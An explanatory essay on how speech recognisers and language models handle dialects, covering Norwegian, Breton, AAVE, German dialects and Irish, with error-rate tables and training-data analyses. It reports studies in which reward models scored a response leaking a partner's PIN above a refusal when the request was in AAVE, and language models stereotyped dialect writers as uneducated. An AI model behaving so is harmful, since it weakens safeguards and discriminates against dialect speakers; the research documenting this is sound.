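# Whose Speech Norms Should Voice and Language Models Follow?

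## Dialects, standards and what it means to give a model a speech norm

Norwegian pupils can write their schoolwork with speech recognition, software that turns speech into text. They press a button in Word, talk, and edit what appears. This is harder for a child from a home where everyone speaks a strong local dialect than for a classmate with an urban accent. *Calls for a more nuanced debate on digital tools in schools* (Wehus, 2024) describes the doctoral research of Marianne Engen Matre, who studied dictation in lower secondary schools and found that pupils with distinctive dialects "had to conform to the Kristiansand dialect", the speech of the main city in the south. Speakers of Eastern Norwegian, the dialect of the area around Oslo, got even better results.

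Such an outcome can arise unintentionally from which recordings the developers had and which spellings the transcribers used. The makers of speech synthesis (software that turns text into speech) and language models (programs that produce and rewrite text) also settle on some form of a language, whether or not they notice. The choice rarely draws attention in a large language with an old standard, but in a minority language, where recordings are scarce and speakers disagree about the right form, it can favour one region over another or spread a way of speaking that older generations never used.

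### Dialect, standard, prestige

A dialect is a regional or social form of a language, with its own sounds, words and grammar. Linguists use the word without implying a ranking, but other people often do imply one. In *Dialect, Language, Nation*, a paper on how languages acquire standards, Haugen (1966) remarked that people tend to think of a dialect as a language excluded from polite society. Piedmontese, spoken in north-west Italy, has long been written and studied by grammarians, yet it is considered "only" a dialect because Italy based its standard language on Tuscan.

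A standard is a form of a language that institutions such as schools and academies have selected, written down as rules and promoted. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi 2026), a paper on language models and non-standard speech, stresses the role of institutions, since many groups have conventions about how to talk but a standard has schools and offices to enforce it. A prestige norm is a way of speaking that people treat as better and move towards, and it doesn't need institutions behind it. Americans, for example, have long treated upper-class speech as correct without an academy to rule on the matter.

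Standard language ideology is the belief that one uniform version of a language is correct and that variation is error. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, trace this ideology in language models that "correct" African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, into Standard American English. A writer who wanted only a spelling check gets back text in a different dialect.

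### How a community makes a standard

Haugen divided the making of a standard into four steps. One is selection, the choice of a model from which to derive the norm. This is easy where everyone speaks alike, but that seldom happens. Otherwise, choosing one group's speech favours that group, giving its members "prestige as norm-bearers" and a head start in the competition for power and position. Groups of equal standing resist such a choice. They may instead agree on a dialect that lies between the extremes, or construct a new form by reconstructing a common ancestor, going back to old texts, or combining the most widely used variants. These methods can easily conflict.

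Codification fixes the chosen form's spelling, grammar and vocabulary, ideally with as little variation as possible. Elaboration extends the form to new uses, such as science and government, and ideally to as many as possible. Acceptance comes when people adopt the norm, and Haugen thought they would make the effort only if they gained something by it, such as a job, social standing or membership in a nation.

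In practice the steps overlap. Lodge, in *Acceptance*, considers the distinction between selection and acceptance useful for exposition but ultimately artificial, since both are social processes that change a dialect's status. Standardization can also stop partway. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, with equal official status, but no official norm for speech, and members of parliament and newsreaders use their dialects. Irish has an official written standard while its spoken dialects remain distinct, and Basque has a common standard that schools teach.

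### How the models learn

Developers train a speech recogniser on recordings paired with human transcripts. The recogniser converts each stretch of sound into numbers that record the sound's energy at each pitch over time, then predicts the text. The training procedure adjusts the recogniser's internal settings to make the human transcript a little more likely next time. Over thousands of hours of recordings, the recogniser learns which sounds go with which words. It also learns what a transcriber would have written, which may differ from what the speaker said.

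*Whispering in Norwegian* (Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) shows where such data come from. The team fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The first round used 22,184 hours, of which 16,518 came from the public broadcaster's subtitled programmes and most of the rest from audiobooks and parliament. Subtitle writers condense what people say, and audiobook narrators read out written prose. The team also had recordings of close to 1,000 speakers from different dialect areas, but these speakers were reading aloud, which shifts speech towards the written language. The data therefore contain less dialect grammar and vocabulary than the range of speakers suggests.

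Speech synthesis works in the other direction, from text to speech. Developers record one or more people reading a script, and the model learns to produce the sounds that go with the text. Its accent comes largely from those people, so choosing a voice also means choosing a dialect.

A language model learns from text alone, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage across an enormous collection. Platzgummer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the linguist Schneider, argue that this became possible only because standard languages, mass schooling and literacy had already produced text uniform enough to model statistically. The pieces themselves are also biased, because software called a tokeniser cuts text into them according to how often they occur in the training data. The tokeniser of BERT, a widely used model, splits the English word "tokenization" into two sensible parts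 but splits the Irish equivalent, "ionchomharthú", into five, cutting through letter pairs that spell a single sound. Dialect spellings are rarer still and can be split into even smaller pieces. Providers often charge by the piece, so dialect writers pay more for the same content, and each piece gives the model less meaning to work with.

### Counting errors

Developers usually compare recognisers by their word error rate. They line up the output with a reference transcript that a person has written and count the wrong words (S, for substitutions), the missing words (D, for deletions) and the added words (I, for insertions). They divide the sum by N, the number of words in the reference:

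WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a ten-word reference contains "vet", Norwegian for "know", and the recogniser writes "veit" but gets the other nine words right, the word error rate is 10 per cent. Because added words count as errors, the rate can pass 100 per cent, as it did when Kummervold and colleagues ran the smaller versions of the original Whisper on Nynorsk. The largest version had an error rate of 30.0 per cent on that test, and fine-tuning reduced it to 12.6 per cent. On a Bokmål test, fine-tuning the same model reduced the rate from 10.4 to 6.6 per cent.

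"Vet" and "veit" are both correct Norwegian. *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022), which presents a collection of transcribed parliamentary speech, uses this pair to argue that the measure penalizes variants no reader would consider a serious mistake. The written standards allow many such options, most of which correspond to differences between dialects.

### Four choices in one target

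A model's linguistic target is the set of forms its makers aim at. Choosing a target means deciding which forms the system should understand, produce and correct towards, and which forms testers should score it against.

In the Norwegian project, the answers differ for understanding, output, correction and scoring. The developers want the recogniser to understand every dialect, which is hard, given that one corpus of Nordic dialects records 38 pronunciations of the word for "who". They want it to produce consistent Bokmål or Nynorsk whatever the speaker's dialect, since readers expect that of minutes and subtitles. The correction they have in mind is narrower. Both written standards permit several spellings and the output switches between them, so they propose having a language model rewrite the training text in one consistent style. This would be codification in Haugen's sense, done during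 data cleaning. The output is scored against whichever permitted variant the reference contains.

A speech recogniser's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which transcript testers treat as correct. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) describes four hours of recordings of children's stories, read by professional speakers in the dialects of Bavaria's seven regions. A transcriber wrote down each sentence twice, once as spoken and once in Standard German, and the two versions differed, on average, in 57 per cent of their words. A recogniser that transcribed the dialect perfectly would therefore get more than half the words wrong if testers scored it against the Standard German text. The best system tested, Whisper large-v3, had an error rate of 31 per cent when it turned dialect recordings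 into Standard German, against 9 per cent for Standard German recordings.

Some of those errors are debatable. One narrator says "da Mathilda ihr Geldstück", literally "the Mathilda her coin", where Standard German has "Mathildas Geldstück". Whisper wrote "der Mathilda ihr Geldstück", which keeps the dialect grammar but uses standard spelling. Many Germans would say this informally, but it counts as an error. But for words that belong only to a dialect, Whisper got 63 per cent plainly wrong.

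The software's design also affected how close the output was to the dialect. Whisper produces text with a component that works like a language model, and its output was nearly always closer to the standard transcript. Systems that map sound to letters more directly stayed closer to the dialect in letter-by-letter comparisons. A team that chooses a design for its accuracy may therefore also be choosing a written norm.

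Swiss German recognisers understand one variety and produce another, since people speak dialect to them and they write Standard German. In effect they translate, and a sentence can have several good translations. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports a word error rate of 25.6 per cent for one such system. Counts that allow for alternative wordings lower the rate to 13.8 per cent and, at their most lenient, 8.5 per cent. On the most lenient count, well over half of the apparent errors were differences in wording.

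Standard output has practical advantages. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested programs that sort text by topic or user intent on Swiss German transcripts, and they performed well when the transcripts were close to Standard German. But some researchers start with a literal dialect transcript and then adapt its words and grammar to the standard, which keeps the dialect version for anyone who prefers it. German dialect speakers have expressed interest in both kinds of output.

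### Breton: a new norm without machines

Revitalization, the organised effort to increase the speakers and uses of a declining language, was producing new norms well before anyone trained a model. Breton, the Celtic language of Brittany in north-west France, is one example. After the Second World War, parents almost entirely stopped passing it on. In the district of St Méen, all schoolchildren spoke Breton in 1946, but only one in ten did by 1952, according to *Transmission of Breton among immersion-school students*, a study of teenagers at a Breton-language secondary school. French society had long treated the language as backward, and wartime separatists who sided with the Nazis deepened the stigma.

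Diwan, a network of schools that teach through Breton, began in 1977 with a single school for children aged two to six. By September 2019 Breton-medium classes of all kinds had 18,890 pupils, about 3 per cent of the pupils in Brittany. A 2018 survey estimated that there were 207,000 fluent speakers, with an average age of 70, and suggested that 90 per cent of speakers aged 15 to 24 had learned the language through formal education. Most older speakers are traditional speakers, who acquired Breton at home in a community that still spoke it, while most younger ones are new speakers, who learned it mainly at school or as adults and use it regularly.

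Most schools teaching Breton chose the standard, which makes textbooks practical and suits pupils from Rennes or Nantes, who have no local Breton. But the standard smooths away regional differences, and many older speakers, who went to school in French and used Breton only close to home, find it inaccessible. The linguist Nancy Dorian found the same problem in East Sutherland, in northern Scotland, where Gaelic speakers could not follow Gaelic radio because it used an unfamiliar standard. Breton revivalists widened the gap by coining words from Celtic roots to replace French loans. *Language Shift, Diglossia and Dialectal Variation in Western Brittany* criticises the new standard as highly prescriptive and purist, and argues that it takes little account of how people around Quimper and Quimperlé speak. In a doctoral thesis, Hornsby describes a general pattern in which revivals try to recreate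 an idealised language but produce hybrid forms that the community contests.

Researchers disagree about how far the two kinds of Breton differ. Earlier writers held that new speakers carry over French stress and word order and neglect mutation, the change of a word's first consonant in certain settings ("ti" is "house", "ma zi" is "my house"). Kennard (2019), in *Morphosyntactic and morphophonological variation in Breton*, tested mutation and one verb construction across generations and found that new speakers did not differ greatly from traditional ones. Schoolchildren lagged behind, but the adults' results suggested that learners can become fully proficient with enough exposure to Breton. The results of the secondary-school study were consistent with these findings. Teenagers made the expected mutation after "a" in 86 per cent of cases, against 96 per cent for adults. For adjectives after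 feminine nouns, the figures were 33 and 69 per cent. The adult group included traditional speakers, so the grammar-book rules do not fully describe their speech either.

*Variation in Breton word stress* found that older speakers largely kept the expected stress pattern, while younger speakers varied more from person to person. Kennard (2024), in *Stress in Modern Breton*, disputes the idea that new speakers simply use a French pattern. Vocabulary seems to be the best-established difference, though Davies-Deacon, Carruthers and O Mainnin (2020), in *New speaker language and identity*, warn that stereotypes colour this contrast too. When Cox (2025), in *Revisiting authenticity in the Breton lexicon*, surveyed an online Breton community, respondents called older native speakers' Breton the most authentic but rated recent coinages the most authentic words. New speakers overwhelmingly used the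 coinages.

Learners do not just absorb the standard around them. In *Children prefer natives*, Jouitteau studied young adults who had grown up with Breton and found dialect features in their speech. This suggests they gave more weight to confident traditional speakers than to hesitant second-language speakers of the standard. Few pupils have traditional speakers to learn from. Of the 33 teenagers in the secondary-school study who described their home lives, four named a grandparent among the people they spoke Breton with.

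## How training narrows the range of speech a model produces

A language model learns from whatever text its developers collect, much as a Breton pupil without traditional speakers at home learns from whatever Breton there is to hear. The developers then filter out pages they consider poor, cut the rest into tokens (the small pieces a model reads and writes), train the model to predict them, tune it with human ratings, and set a rule for picking words when it writes. Minority forms can become rarer at every step. Most measurements of this come from English, because it has the open collections and matched dialect texts that such tests need.

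### Collecting and filtering text

Even a standard as well established as British English, which schools, governments and newspapers support in many countries, can be a minority in training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants and counted them in six collections that developers use for training. To catch differences in grammar and phrasing, they also compared short word sequences with American and British books. By this broader measure, the American share ranged from 72 per cent in Wikipedia to 80 per cent in a collection of books, leaving British English with about a quarter.

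Dialects without institutional support are far rarer in training data than those that have it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mainly English collections for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which they call African American Language. AAVE made up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in the general collections and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. The usual sources of Basque text, such as Wikipedia, also contain very little non-standard writing. But *BERnaT* (2025) found that in the most varied Basque collection, 73 per cent of the sentences in an average document were non-standard.

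The AAVE counts come from a classifier that earlier researchers built on tweets, and it makes many mistakes. When three AAVE speakers read a sample of the pages it had flagged in one collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers thought that 51 per cent of the genuine-looking pages were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some of these came from company social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The training data therefore contains little AAVE, and part of that is imitation.

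Developers then clean the collection. C4, a widely used set of web pages, leaves out any page that contains a term from a block list. The list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those classified as AAVE, as calculated from Deas and colleagues' counts for C4 with and without it. It removed many texts that readers found offensive, as intended. In the AAVE that remained, leaving out "is", as in "he running", was much less prominent, though it had been the most frequent dialect feature before the filtering.

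Other filters judge quality. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of such filters, describes many that score a page by its similarity to texts the developers regard as good, and others that drop pages a language identifier doesn't recognise as English. The reference texts are usually Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that choosing them is a value judgement, although developers tend to treat it as neutral. In Haugen's terms, engineers are selecting a norm, and they do so without public discussion.

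Deas and colleagues ran 16 of the filters on equal numbers of AAVE and mainstream English pages, and 13 were more likely to discard the AAVE pages. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so formal reference texts don't always make a filter more likely to discard a dialect. Developers could also do without these filters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) considers it an open question whether they help at all, and notes that the makers of two large collections, RefinedWeb and Dolma, skipped them. Both contain 0.12 per cent AAVE, compared with 0.07 per cent in C4. The gain is small because the web pages contained so little AAVE to begin with.

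### Cutting text into tokens

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested whether models do worse on dialects because rare spellings break into more tokens, as many researchers have assumed. The test was part of a broader study of how models handle English dialects, and it used three sets of paired texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and a dialect. The first set paired tweets in AAVE with versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English. The second used rule-based software to convert texts into AAVE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The third contained 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both AAVE and Standard American English.

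Yang first used a model that scores similarity to check that the pairs matched in meaning. The rule-made pairs scored above 0.98 and the tweets 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. AAVE needed on average 0.07 more tokens per word than Standard American English. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

Eight language models all solved fewer problems when the problems were written in AAVE, with gaps of 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. To test whether tokens caused the gap, Yang had nine models read the problems one character at a time. If the usual tokens were the cause, the gap should have closed, but it widened for five models and narrowed for four. The test rules out a problem with how text is split when a model reads it, but the same splitting could still have done harm during training, because all nine models had learned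 English from ordinary tokens.

### Learning the proportions

A simple example shows what pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the collected text, does to a minority form. Suppose that 70 per cent of the data use form A, such as "color", and 30 per cent use form B, "colour". Each time, the procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the form that actually appeared. If the model gives A the probability p, its average penalty is

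L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. A model that learns perfectly therefore reproduces the proportions of its data, so pre-training alone doesn't narrow anything in this example. Form B is still the less likely prediction everywhere. Similarly, all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei checked gave British forms a lower probability than American ones, even when both forms took the same number of tokens.

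The difference for AAVE was larger than a spelling preference. Yang found that the penalty across nine pre-trained models was 0.56 higher per token for AAVE than for the same content in Standard American English. Because the penalty is logarithmic, a typical AAVE token received a little over half the probability of a typical token in the Standard American English version.

Yang also compared gradients, the adjustments a text would cause to a model's settings. The same problem in two dialects ought to cause nearly the same adjustments. On a scale where 1 means two sets of adjustments point in the same direction, unrelated problems in Standard American English averaged 0.57, but a problem and its own AAVE version averaged only 0.35. The average gap was 2.64 standard deviations. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters at random had about the same effect as switching to AAVE.

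This comparison may overstate the effect, because the unrelated problems came from the same test set and share its textbook style, which probably made their gradients similar. The study also measured only finished models, so it can't show when in training the gap arises. And it covers only English dialects. Irish or Basque models learn from far less text, and the effect there could differ in size or kind.

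### Raters and reward models

After pre-training, developers tune the model to give useful answers. People write example answers and choose between pairs of outputs. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores outputs so that further training can favour the high-scoring ones. The texts used for tuning are no more varied than the web. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms made up 76 per cent of 28.9 million occurrences in 21 public tuning datasets, and 81 per cent in the sets used for preferences, reward models and safety.

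Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, observes that developers typically tell raters to put correctness, accuracy and consistency first, and argues that in practice this means standard English. An earlier study of annotators in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States found that many felt constrained by quality-control rules that were built on Western norms and tended to strip out the annotators' own English. Ugwuanyi uses the philosopher Farhang Erfani's term "subjectification" for the way raters may then come to accept the system's standard of good language, even when it ranks their own speech lower.

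Ugwuanyi bases this argument on other people's studies and didn't analyse the instructions themselves or test whether different ones would lead to a different model. The mechanism is still plausible, because raters who ignore the rules risk having their work rejected.

Some commentators believe that raters also influence how models write. A journalist and an AI researcher attributed ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to OpenAI's Nigerian raters. Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" occurred at most 1.7 times per million words in a large corpus of online news from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023, which fits the spread of AI writing tools. But the phrase was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria was not near the top, so the Nigerian explanation has little support. It nevertheless led people to treat formal words that many Africans learned at school as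 a sign that a machine had written the text.

Scores have their largest effect when developers use them to choose which answers to train on. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the scorer picks the best, and the developers train the model further on those. If the 70/30 model writes four versions each time and the scorer always gives form A the higher mark, form B is picked only when all four versions use it, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081. After one round of training on the picked answers, form B would fall from 30 per cent of uses to less than 1 per cent, although nobody decided that it was wrong.

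Real scorers reward many things at once, so the shift is usually smaller. In *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)*, Lane (2026) tuned an Irish synthetic voice on the best of four samples, and the share of Munster pronunciations rose from 86 to 89 per cent.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was already labeled better, either because people had chosen it or because a stronger model had written it. When the researchers converted the texts to AAVE using fixed rules, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. Some of these errors matter for safety. When a question in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer containing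 a PIN. With the question in AAVE, it scored the answer containing a PIN higher. The models also scored mainstream English replies higher than AAVE replies, even when the user had written in AAVE.

All 17 reward models scored mainstream English higher than AAVE generated by rules. When Mire and colleagues instead used AAVE that people had written, with human translations into mainstream English, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAVE higher, and two showed no clear difference. Rule-generated dialect can sound odd, so awkward text may explain part of the first result. The second test also has a weakness because the models scored the texts without a prompt, which is not how developers normally use them.

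Yang found similar instability in ten newer reward models. Given the same problem and the same correct answer, they scored the standard version higher for programming and the AAVE version slightly higher for logic and planning, with no reliable difference for mathematics. All the effects were small. One 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama, Meta's open model, scored the standard higher, while a related model, built on a version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions, scored AAVE higher. When Yang showed the reward models single words out of context, they scored words found only in dialect texts higher than words found only in standard ones. Unlike the scorer in the example, which consistently favours the standard, these reward models don't consistently favour either variety, so they can't be relied on to correct an imbalance in the data.

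### Choosing words

When a model writes, it produces a probability for every possible next token, and a rule then picks one. Plain sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the 70/30 model writes form A 70 per cent of the time. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, T, to make the output more predictable. The share of form A then becomes

0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

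At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of form A is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5 per cent, which leaves 15.5 per cent for form B. If the rule always takes the most likely token, form B never appears, even though it makes up three in ten cases in the data and the model's internal probabilities haven't changed.

Dialects differ in many features at once, so a model that chooses each feature independently can mix dialects within a sentence. Suppose a sentence has three places where American and British English differ, such as "truck" or "lorry", "gotten" or "got", and "color" or "colour", and the model independently picks the American form 70 per cent of the time at each. All three will be American in 34.3 per cent of sentences (0.7 cubed) and British in 2.7 per cent (0.3 cubed). The remaining 63 per cent will mix the two, as in "The lorry had gotten a new color", which few people anywhere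 would write.

| Rule for picking words | Form A / form B | All three A | All three B | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 70 / 30 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 63.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.5 / 15.5 | 60.3% | 0.4% | 39.3% |
| Always the likeliest | 100 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the mixing, but only by removing form B. Users of form B would want a fair share of sentences to be consistently in their dialect, and none of the three rules gives them that.

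Real models mix less than this, because each prediction depends on the words before it. Once "lorry" has appeared, "colour" becomes more likely. If that dependence were perfect, plain sampling would give 70 per cent American sentences, 30 per cent British ones and no blends. But Nayeem and Rafiei found that asking for British English moved the output towards British forms without always overcoming the American default. Ugwuanyi reports that the linguist Christian Mair had the same experience with ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi also describes a case with a less documented variety, in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to reproduce an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language.

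### How models judge people who write in dialect

Training data also contain opinions about dialects and associations with the people who speak them. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, looked for both in ten language models. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated each article literally into Standard German and a native speaker corrected the translations, giving 350 pairs of texts with the same content.

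In the first task, each model read about two writers, one using dialect and one using the standard, and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of them. Half the adjectives fitted a stereotype about dialect speakers, such as "illiterate", and half fitted its opposite, such as "scholarly". The researchers converted the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no pattern and 1 means that the dialect writer got all the stereotyped adjectives and the standard writer got all the others. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for education. Scores differed reliably from zero in all but seven of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of cue. Surveys find that Germans consider some dialects friendlier than the standard, but the models more often assigned the unfriendly adjectives to the dialect writer.

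The second task was closer to real use. The model wrote short profiles of the two writers and then recommended, for example, which of them should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which one for farmworkers. Only three of the 120 combinations showed no reliable bias. To give an idea of size, the study reports Cohen's d, the average bias divided by how much the scores vary, with 0.8 conventionally counting as large. For the education trait, d ranged from 0.15 for a small model, Aya 8B, to 1.15 for a large one, Qwen2.5 72B, when the models saw only the texts. When the prompt simply labelled one writer as a dialect user, the range was 0.40 to 2.96. (In the adjective task some values passed 10, but only because those models answered almost identically every time.)

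Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones of the same family. When the models made recommendations from the texts alone, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a reliable difference. Katharina von der Wense, one of the researchers, warned in AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) that employers and schools increasingly use such systems where people take language as a sign of competence. The bias probably also narrows what the models write, since a model that links dialect with a lack of education is unlikely to use dialect when asked for an educated style.

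Two further checks tested whether the bias came from the method. The models might have treated dialect as text full of typos, so Bui and colleagues also gave them Standard German with about half the words randomly damaged. The bias against real dialect was stronger than the bias against damaged text for every trait except friendliness. The original tasks also made the models choose between two writers. When eight of the models were allowed to answer "none" or "both", the bias shrank but remained for almost every trait.

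## Irish speech recognition across three dialects

Irish has no spoken standard, whereas Bui and colleagues could compare each German dialect with a standard that millions of people speak. Irish has three main dialects, those of Ulster in the north, Connacht in the west and Munster in the south. *Cross-dialect lexicon optimisation for an endangered language ASR system* (Lonergan, Qian and colleagues, 2022) traces the lack of a spoken standard to the early 17th century, when the overthrow of the Gaelic order cut short the development of one. Famine and emigration in the 19th century left small communities with little contact with each other, and their speech drifted apart.

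Those communities survive in the Gaeltacht, scattered Irish-speaking districts mostly on the west coast. Far more people learn Irish at school, where it is compulsory. In the Republic's 2022 census, almost 1.9 million people said they could speak it, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside education.

Written Irish does have a standard, An Caighdeán Oifigiúil ("the official standard"). Government translators introduced it in 1958 for their own use, and it spread to nearly all official writing once the Department of Education adopted it. In March 2026 the Houses of the Oireachtas Commission announced another revision in a public notice, *Review of An Caighdeán Oifigiúil* (2026). Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish*, call the standard artificial and note that it reflects no spoken variety. The *Houses of the Oireachtas Commission (Amendment)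 Act 2013* defines it as the form for legislation and a guide for writing, and gives it no role in speech. Developers of an Irish recogniser therefore can't start with the standard accent and add others later, as developers usually do in larger languages.

### What standard spelling hides

Irish spelling is old, and one spelling often covers several pronunciations. The end of "dúnfaidh" ("will close") sounds roughly like "hee" in Ulster, "huh" in Connacht and "hig" in Munster. A recogniser should transcribe all three as "dúnfaidh", so the transcript doesn't show the speaker's dialect.

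A pronunciation dictionary shared across dialects lets developers of Irish speech recognisers avoid choosing one pronunciation. Older recognisers rely on a dictionary that lists how each word sounds, and Lonergan and colleagues compared five such dictionaries. Three covered one dialect each, and a fourth listed every variant. The fifth, the shared dictionary, used abstract units, so that "saol" ("life") had one entry for both the "ee" vowel of Ulster and Connacht and the "ay" vowel of Munster. It gave a word error rate of 8.78 per cent, against 8.85 for the dictionary with every variant and 9.23 to 9.31 for the single-dialect ones. These differences are small and come from little more than an hour of test speech, but the shared dictionary did at least as well as the one with every variant and had about half the entries.

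Standard spelling also avoids penalizing dialect speakers for their pronunciation. When Lane scored recordings sound by sound against a single reference pronunciation, the error rate was 0.61 for native speakers from the Gaeltacht and 0.23 for speakers without a label, many of whom were probably learners.

Dialect words and grammar are harder to handle. For "starting", an Ulster speaker may say "ag toiseacht" where the standard has "ag tosú". Trinity College Dublin's *Treoirlínte tras-scríofa* (2012), the rules for a Trinity corpus of spoken Irish, required transcribers to write everything the speaker said, including "ag toiseacht", without correcting the grammar. Transcribers also had to use standard spelling and write word endings that the speaker had dropped. In their guidelines for such transcripts, Frenda, Uí Dhonnchadha and Welby left out dialect pronunciation, apart from a list of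 exceptions, because software can generate much of it from the standard spelling.

Some transcribers may go further and replace the dialect words too. As with the Bavarian recordings, the score then depends on the reference transcript. If a speaker says "toiseacht" but the reference has "tosú", a recogniser that writes "toiseacht" is marked wrong, and one that substitutes the standard word scores better. Training on standardised transcripts would also teach a recogniser to make this substitution.

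### Twelve training sets

The 2022 tests came from ABAIR, a Trinity College Dublin project that builds speech technology for Irish, including synthetic voices for each dialect. Error rates were lowest for Munster speakers with every dictionary. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained 12 recognisers on different mixtures of recordings to see how far the training data caused such differences.

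All 12 models started from XLS-R, a model already trained on speech in 128 languages. The smaller balanced set had 16 hours of people reading aloud in each dialect, plus about 5 hours of non-native speech. The larger one added 30 hours per dialect of mostly conversational broadcast speech. The researchers made other sets by removing one dialect from each balanced set or adding 30 hours of one dialect to the smaller set. They also cut the smaller set to 37 hours while keeping it balanced, to separate the effect of losing a dialect from the effect of having less data.

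The test set had 2.5 hours of speech, balanced by dialect and gender, from speakers who did not appear in the training data. Recognisers often include a language model that helps them choose likely word sequences. The team left it out because Irish text collections have no dialect labels and might favour one dialect without anyone noticing. As a result, all the word error rates below, in per cent, are higher than those of a finished product.

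| Training data | Hours | All speakers | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balanced set | 53.5 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Small balanced set, cut down | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Small set without Ulster | 37.9 | 41.7 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Small set without Connacht | 36.7 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| Small set without Munster | 37.2 | 42.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
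| Small set + 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 |
| Small set + 30 hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| Small set + 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 29.1 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
| Large balanced set | 143.5 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Large set without Ulster | 97.9 | 33.5 | 46.1 | 28.0 | 22.8 |
| Large set without Connacht | 96.7 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
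| Large set without Munster | 97.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 35.8 |

Accuracy differed between dialects even when each had equal hours of training data. With the large balanced set, the error rate was 26.3 per cent for Ulster speakers, 23.7 for Connacht speakers and 20.0 for Munster speakers. Increasing the balanced data from 53.5 to 143.5 hours cut every dialect's error rate by more than a quarter, but the gap between Ulster and Munster only shrank from 6.7 points to 6.3.

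Removing the Ulster recordings from the large set raised the Ulster error rate from 26.3 to 46.1 per cent, and removing the Munster recordings raised the Munster rate from 20.0 to 35.8. Part of each rise comes from losing about 46 hours of data, but the results from the small sets show that most of it comes from losing the dialect itself. With roughly 37 hours of training data, the Ulster rate was 39.7 per cent when the data included Ulster recordings and 52.7 when it didn't.

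Connacht speakers depended much less on recordings of their own dialect. Their error rate rose to 30.5 per cent without those recordings and almost as much, to 29.2 per cent, without the Munster ones. Munster speakers, by contrast, did far worse without Munster data than without Connacht data. The researchers infer that Ulster Irish sounds the most distant of the three dialects and that Connacht Irish lies between the other two, as it does geographically. A Connacht speaker can therefore benefit from most of a balanced corpus, while an Ulster speaker benefits mainly from the Ulster third. This doesn't explain why Munster speakers had the lowest error rates despite gaining less from the other dialects' recordings than Connacht speakers do.

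### Who should get the next 30 hours?

Suppose a team has the small balanced set and enough money to record 30 more hours in one dialect. Three of the 12 systems show the likely effect of choosing each dialect. The team might want the lowest average error, the lowest error for the worst-served dialect, or the smallest gap between the best- and worst-served dialects.

| Next 30 hours | Average error | Worst-served dialect | Gap in points |
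|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | Ulster, 37.4 | 6.7 |
| Ulster | 28.5 | Ulster, 31.0 | 5.2 |
| Connacht | 30.4 | Ulster, 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Munster | 29.1 | Ulster, 34.5 | 10.9 |

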